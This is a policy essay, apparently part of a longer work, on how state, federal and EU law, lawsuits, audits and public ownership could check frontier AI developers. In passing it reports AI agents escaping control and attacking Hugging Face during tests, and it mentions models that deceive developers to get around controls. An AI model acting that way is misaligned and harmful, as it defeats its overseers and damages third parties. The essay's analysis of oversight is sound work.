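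Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious concern for a company worried about the pace of AI, and publishing everything might do harm, but a company could use the same argument to withhold almost any evidence about its research. METR could question Anthropic and judge its answers, but it could not compel an answer or impose a penalty.

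### The new AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives outsiders some of that power. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

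To protect trade secrets or security, these companies can redact what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. So a public official investigating a company would know that the evidence existed.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and covers a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception. Whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face is debatable, since the attack injured nobody and began in a cybersecurity test.

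Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter, based on the revenue Mowshowitz reports. The publicity and the investigation would hurt a company this large more than the fine.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report. These protections may matter more than the fines, because an employee can reveal something an attorney general wouldn't know to ask about. The SEC goes further and pays people whose tips lead to large penalties.

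A weakness of SB 53 is that companies write the frameworks it enforces. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. No penalty under the law is publicly known. A company could protect itself from such accusations by promising less, although customers and regulators could see that it had.

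New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower provisions of its own.

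Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and blamed Congress and the president for not passing something similar, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the law follows the California and New York models but also requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices. An auditor could compare a company's private estimates with its public ones, as METR did, but without needing an invitation. How much the audits reveal will depend on who chooses the auditors and how much they can publish.

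The European Union has the strongest penalties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and summarize their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. EU whistleblower protections now cover people who report breaches of the act.

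The EU duties mostly concern models that a company makes available in Europe, so they are less useful for models that are never released. All of these laws also use computing power to determine which developers or models get the closest scrutiny. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could escape the duties.

### California's case against OpenAI

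California Attorney General Rob Bonta used two older and much broader laws to sue the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the attack on Hugging Face, filing the case in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses them of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

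According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored warning signs before about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. California also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while disclosing only 27 of those incidents publicly. Bonta had served the company with a subpoena on September 30. If the figures are right, an official who could legally demand answers learned of about three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed to the public.

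OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It cites the technical and independent reports it has published since July, and its stronger safeguards. Even if the problem is common, that doesn't excuse misleading people about it, but OpenAI's complaint is fair if California ignores similar conduct by other companies. The Unfair Competition Law also applies to Anthropic, and the difference between its public and private August reports raises a milder version of the question of whether it misled people.

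California is asking the court to order the defendants to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted one violation by each of the two defendants for each of fifty undisclosed incidents, the total would be $250,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of money meant for charity, so orders to change OpenAI's testing would probably do the public more good than large fines.

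The nuisance claim is less certain. California courts accepted a similar theory against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers. The attack on Hugging Face reached five customer datasets, so the state will probably have to show that OpenAI's way of testing models endangers the wider public. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's claims.

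People who can show a specific injury can also sue for themselves. Fortune reported in June that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to self-harm and violence. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books, and made a $450 million payment in August 2026, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A translator whose books were among them could share in that money, but copyright law doesn't help her if her only complaint is that Claude now does her job.

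### The acts that the law hardly reaches

The table sets these checks against what the companies do. It includes charity law, which covers OpenAI's nonprofit but not Anthropic's fund.

| Check and who can use it | Policy proposals | Gifts | Control of the company and its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware's balancing duty: stockholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed stock | Very unlikely | Investors could challenge a gift; people left out could not | Covers directors' decisions, but courts defer to them |
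| Securities law: the SEC, prosecutors and investors | Only if a statement misleads investors | Companies must disclose material costs to shareholders | Companies must disclose voting rights and material risks |
| State AI laws: mainly attorneys general | No | No | Safety frameworks and incidents at the largest developers |
| EU AI Act: the European Commission | No | No | Testing, incidents and access to the European market |
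| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws: the attorney general | Very unlikely | Only deceptive claims about a gift | Safety conduct and claims; case pending against OpenAI |
| Charity law: attorneys general | Limits political campaigning by charities | The OpenAI Foundation must spend on charitable purposes | The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring |

Nobody can sue OpenAI because its tax plan is vague or leaves out antitrust. An attorney general could act if the OpenAI Foundation spent its money on luxuries for its directors, but not because it funded cancer research instead of retraining. Illustrators whom Anthropic's fund passed over would have even less legal recourse. Civil rights law can stop a donor from choosing recipients by race, but not from preferring translators to illustrators. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, from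 running a grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court treated the contest as a contract and thought it probably broke a ban on racial discrimination in contracts.

American courts protect political speech and donations for reasons that many of the companies' critics would share. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that barred banks and other businesses from spending money to oppose a referendum on income tax. It held that the value of speech in informing the public "does not depend upon the identity of its source". If officials could penalize a company for proposing a self-interested tax plan, they could do the same to a union. One court found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which suggests that the danger is real.

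Private giving also lets people support causes that a government dislikes. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to reveal its members. In 2021 the Court relied on that decision when it struck down a California rule that made charities name their major donors to the attorney general. An official who could approve or reject a gift's beneficiaries would have far more power over unpopular causes than one who only knew the donors' names.

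These reasons are strong for a policy paper or an ordinary donation, but weaker for a program that thousands of people depend on for their rent. Since 1970, the Constitution has required a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their benefits. That rule binds only governments, so if Anthropic's fund stopped paying a translator who had come to rely on it, she would be entitled only to what it had promised her.

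## Proposals for stronger public control

The state laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish their own safety rules and follow them. People who want stronger public control have proposed that the government test and license models, that outside auditors inspect the companies, that the public own much of their stock, or that the public choose some of their directors. Each proposal would give someone new power over AI, so its supporters need to explain what gives them the right to use it.

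### Who can stop a release

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published, eight days apart, plans for regulating their own industry. Both plans cover only the most capable models and would require developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and accept outside review. They differ most on what happens when a model does badly in testing.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, evaluate the most capable ones before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also preempt state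 laws on the same risks.

OpenAI's current position is much tougher than its April paper. The company now wants yearly audits and whistleblower protection, and it opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability. This brings it much closer to the California bill it opposed in 2024.

In the essay Anthropic published alongside its plan, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests, and cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) is less definite. It offers several ways to "block or deter" unsafe models and says lawmakers could start with a lighter one. In the version it describes most fully, an agency could act if a developer skipped a required report, used a biased or unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the evaluator or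 the developer found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

The FAA certifies an airliner's design before passengers fly in it, but under Anthropic's list a developer could release a model first and deal with its regulator afterwards.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
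|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | The developer and an outside evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
| Can the government stop a model? | No | Yes, in some versions, directly or through a court |
| If the evaluator runs short of time | The developer may release the model | The agency may penalize the developer |
| State law | Gives way on frontier risks once the federal framework is in place | Stays unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and then gives way only narrowly |

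Neither plan would clearly have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents were taking a test inside the company, so CAISI would have had no release to evaluate, and OpenAI's proposal would require incident reports only for "deployed models". Both plans cover some models that companies use internally, but mainly through periodic reviews, and a review would have had to happen at the right time to prevent the attack.

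### Sequence, definitions and deadlines

Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup that shares the blueprint's title and was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Much of the commentary on the blueprint was about the company's motives, but Khan asked what it would take to make the plan work.

Her main worry is that Congress would displace state laws before the federal replacement works. Preemption can take effect on the same day as the statute, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control and for AI that improves itself, and to certify private assessors. In the meantime, California couldn't enforce its law on those risks. OpenAI partly anticipated this. It wants CAISI to build up its staff and expertise before evaluations become compulsory, and it wants preemption only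 "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But the framework could be in place legally long before CAISI can carry it out. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had actually evaluated a model from each large developer.

The companies' proposals also leave important terms undefined. OpenAI's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on how severe a risk or harm is, but OpenAI never says what counts as severe. Khan compares this to a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Anthropic does better because it borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk, but the agency it proposes could act on a "significant" risk of catastrophe, and people will disagree about whether one chance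 in 10,000 is significant.

Khan also asks who would write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure self-improvement, and the developers would supply much of the data. Congress could then pass a neutral law while the companies helped decide what counts as dangerous, which Khan calls "in effect, an industry regime". She accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and keep the final say over their content.

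Developers get automatic permission to release a model if CAISI misses its deadline, so the number of models evaluated before release depends heavily on CAISI's budget. If five developers each released four covered models a year and CAISI could finish only 12 evaluations on time, eight of the 20 models would be released without one. Developers could increase the number of unevaluated models by submitting them all at once. Khan notes that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, which Anthropic took in about every 13 hours in the third quarter. She suggests that a missed deadline should trigger a short extension instead of automatic permission.

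OpenAI has a respectable reason for denying CAISI a veto, which Khan acknowledges. A veto would put a single government censor between a company and its customers. Publicity before a release and liability after it may be enough for most harms, but they are weakest against catastrophes because a lawsuit cannot undo them.

### Washington since June

The White House soon showed how a government can hold back models without a licensing law. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system to give the government early access to new models. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have authorized such licensing without a statute.

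On June 12, the Commerce Department used an export control directive to restrict access to two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, based on users' nationality. It lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the voluntary program had become an involuntary licensing regime.

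The administration had reportedly finished the detailed framework for this system by early August but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it.

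Under such a system, companies answer to officials who can question them and impose consequences. But voters can't tell whether those officials treat the president's friends and critics alike. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including ones that restrict speech.

Anthropic, which has fought the Pentagon in court, suggests limits on the agency it proposes. The agency might have to sue instead of imposing penalties itself, act only on listed violations, and hold equally capable models to the same standard. But a lawsuit could outlast a model's useful life, so Anthropic would allow temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. And if the agency can't act on its own view of the risk, it can do little about a developer that finds a lenient evaluator.

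Congress has considered several bills without settling on one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks. Developers' duties would depend on their size. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised the new version for its narrower preemption and strong auditing.

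House members have also proposed emergency powers. A bill described in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to PolicyRisk's summary, H.R. 9925 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied the order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million, which might be less than it would earn by keeping the model running, though the bill also mentions criminal liability.

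Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were leading negotiations on a bill that would combine the blocking power Anthropic wants with the preemption OpenAI wants. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the bill would let developers challenge a blocking order in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text and disagreed about who should run the tests.

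Any bill that has not become law by January 3, 2027 will lapse when a new Congress takes over that day. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) counts 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats for the Democrats. That gives them majorities in both chambers, but not the 60 Senate votes normally needed to end debate or the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Committees can issue subpoenas without these supermajorities, so the Democrats could demand the administration's secret framework in the first weeks of the new Congress.

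### Auditors from outside

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that independent experts check developers' safety claims against confidential evidence. The auditors would interview staff and see the inner workings of models, training processes, governance records, and records of how a company allocates computing power. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, so they could have looked at how OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests before the attack on Hugging Face. Their conclusions would expire when an important assumption behind them stopped being true.

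The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet. For now, audits would be better at catching mistakes and wishful thinking than careful deception.

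The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose could improve on METR's reviews of Anthropic, because the full reports would go to the audited company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

An AI company that picks and pays its own auditors can favor firms that go easy on it. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for non-audit work, and collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts, and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Anthropic suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common industry fund or the government could pay them.

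Assigning auditors at random has worked elsewhere. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues had auditors assigned at random to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The result suggests that changing who hires auditors can affect what they report, although smokestack emissions are much easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people.

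Khan questions whether private auditors are necessary. Governments usually rely on them when there are too many companies to inspect, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government inspectors could be quicker to set up and wouldn't depend on developers for business, though they would depend on politicians.

Private auditors would also have a legitimacy problem, since nobody elects them. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" to oversee them, modeled on the body Congress created to oversee accountants after Enron's collapse. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organizations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain work or influence if governments adopted the plan.

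A levy on AI developers could help protect an AI regulator from Congress punishing it with budget cuts. The Federal Reserve has this protection because, as Caputo notes, it funds itself with interest on government securities. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, does not, and WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how recent changes in its leadership and staff have affected its independence. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. That would give the director more influence but no more independence from the administration that restricted Anthropic's models in June.

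American courts have also made it harder to create independent agencies. Caputo traces the trend at least to *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that the president must be free to dismiss a consumer agency's sole director. The Constitution puts no such limit on private companies, so OpenAI or Anthropic could protect its internal safety staff from dismissal even if Congress couldn't give the same protection to the official who regulates the company.

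### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders would make the public an owner of the AI companies as well as their regulator. He announced his plan on June 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, and introduced it on June 18 as the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. A public fund would take 50% of the largest AI companies. The idea came from two law professors, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, who explain in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares instead of cash. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

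Existing shareholders would bear the cost, because the companies would issue new shares instead of paying money, and this would dilute existing stakes. To hand over a fraction f of itself, a company with n shares would issue nf/(1 − f) new ones. At 50%, a company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and a shareholder who owned 10% would then own 5%. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI would fall to 13% unless the law exempted it, leaving less money for charity.

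Under the bill, an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, a bipartisan body modeled on the Federal Reserve, would hold the public's stake. The bill would also guarantee the fund seats on the companies' boards. These seats matter because stock in these companies brings little control. Half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would carry about 25% of the general vote, which elects only three of its seven directors. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints every director, whoever owns the stock. Congress would therefore have to override both companies' charters to guarantee the seats, and the fund could block a decision only if it had enough of them.

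The fund would lose some influence if it regularly sold shares to raise money, although Bearer-Friend and Polcz think it would not. If it sold 4% of its holding each year, it would own about 33% of each company after ten years, even if the companies issued no more stock.

Altman told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, but not with 50%, and he and Trump later indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call this alternative to a tax "another form of corruption". They expect it to produce nonvoting shares or a cut of revenue, which officials would negotiate in private and a later president could cancel. This is a prediction, since nobody had published the deal's terms. But they are right that a president who negotiates with each company can offer lenient regulation in return for stock. A tax that Congress debates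 and applies equally has a better claim to input legitimacy.

The usual objection is that expropriation deters investment. Investors who see a 10% chance that the government will take half of a company should pay about 5% less for its shares. A surprise tax can't discourage investments already made, but investors would wonder whether Congress might impose another, just when AI companies need hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power. The yearly 2.5% share tax that Altman proposed in 2021 would take less at first, and investors could plan for it. The oyster case gives only limited legal support for taking half of a company, because Maryland asked for just 10% of the shells. No court has decided whether taking half of a company is a tax or a seizure for which the Constitution requires payment.

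Public ownership could also weaken public regulation. If the government blocked an important model and the companies' shares fell by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion. Members of Congress whose voters received smaller dividends might not accept that loss, even if an independent commission did.

### Directors the public chooses

Abdul El-Sayed, who campaigned for a US Senate seat in Michigan, supports Sanders's bill and would go further. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* proposes that public bodies appoint, or voters elect, "50%+1" of the directors of every frontier AI company. These directors could not take jobs at major technology companies afterwards. At Anthropic, a majority is four of the seven directors, the number the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects now. Publicly chosen directors could replace the Trust's four and leave the founders their three seats, which would answer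 the complaint that the trustees choose one another.

El-Sayed doesn't specify which public body would appoint the directors. A president who named most of the directors of every AI company would control the companies as well as their regulators. After the events of 2026, people in either party might find that more alarming than the role of Anthropic's trustees.

The precedents El-Sayed cites don't go as far as his plan. One is Norway's seats on the board of the energy company Equinor. Norway owns 67% of Equinor, but it acts through its votes as a shareholder and doesn't put ministers or civil servants on the board. He also cites the Federal Reserve's public-interest directors. Each regional Reserve Bank has nine directors, six of whom are supposed to represent the public, but private banks elect three of those six.

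Germany has more experience of sharing control with people who don't own the company, through a system called codetermination. Under a 1976 law, employees and their unions fill half the seats on the supervisory board of a company with more than 2,000 workers. This board appoints and dismisses the executives. Shareholders can choose its chair, who breaks ties, so the workers can't outvote them. In companies with 500 to 2,000 workers, employees fill a third of the seats.

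The best evidence on the effects of worker directors comes from a change in German law. After August 1994, new stock corporations with fewer than 500 workers no longer had to give employees a third of board seats, but existing ones still did. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker directors didn't raise wages and had no clear effect on profits, and the companies that had them invested more. A less favorable 2004 study by Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found that companies where workers held half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those where workers held a third. That comparison is weaker evidence about cause because the two groups also differ in size, which determines the share of seats workers get.

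The 1994 comparison is evidence against the fear that any loss of shareholder control drives investment away. It is weaker evidence about boards with a public majority, because workers held only a third of the seats in the companies it covered. Workers also have their own interests. In 2023, OpenAI's employees forced the return of a chief executive whose dismissal had put their share sale at risk. In 2026, they helped persuade the company to support a stronger safety law in Illinois. Worker directors might therefore push an AI company toward their own financial interests or toward stronger safety rules, and people outside the company, such as translators, would have no say in which.

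Workers fill half of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the state of Lower Saxony, which has 20% of the shareholder votes, fills two more. Together they hold a majority, but this didn't stop Volkswagen from fitting millions of diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests, which American regulators made public in 2015. Stephan Weil, the state's premier and a member of the board, sent Volkswagen a draft of his speech to the state parliament about the scandal. He said he had only wanted to check the facts and legal points. Still, Lower Saxony depended on the company for jobs and dividends, and a government that relied on AI companies for both would face the same temptation to protect them.

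Public directors may also know too little about the business. Harald Hau and Marcel Thum studied the boards of Germany's 29 largest banks in 2009. Directors of the state-owned banks had less experience in finance, and the banks with less experienced boards lost more in the financial crisis. A public body could appoint experts on frontier AI instead of politicians, but most of those experts have worked for the companies they would oversee.

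Even knowledgeable directors chosen by Americans would have little reason to protect anyone else. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it distinguished between Americans and foreigners. A public majority on Anthropic's board might make the same distinction when deciding who can use a scarce medical model, or might move risky tests to a country whose citizens had no vote. The European Union can respond by setting conditions for access to its market, which companies want to stay in because of its size, but the Philippines has much less bargaining power.
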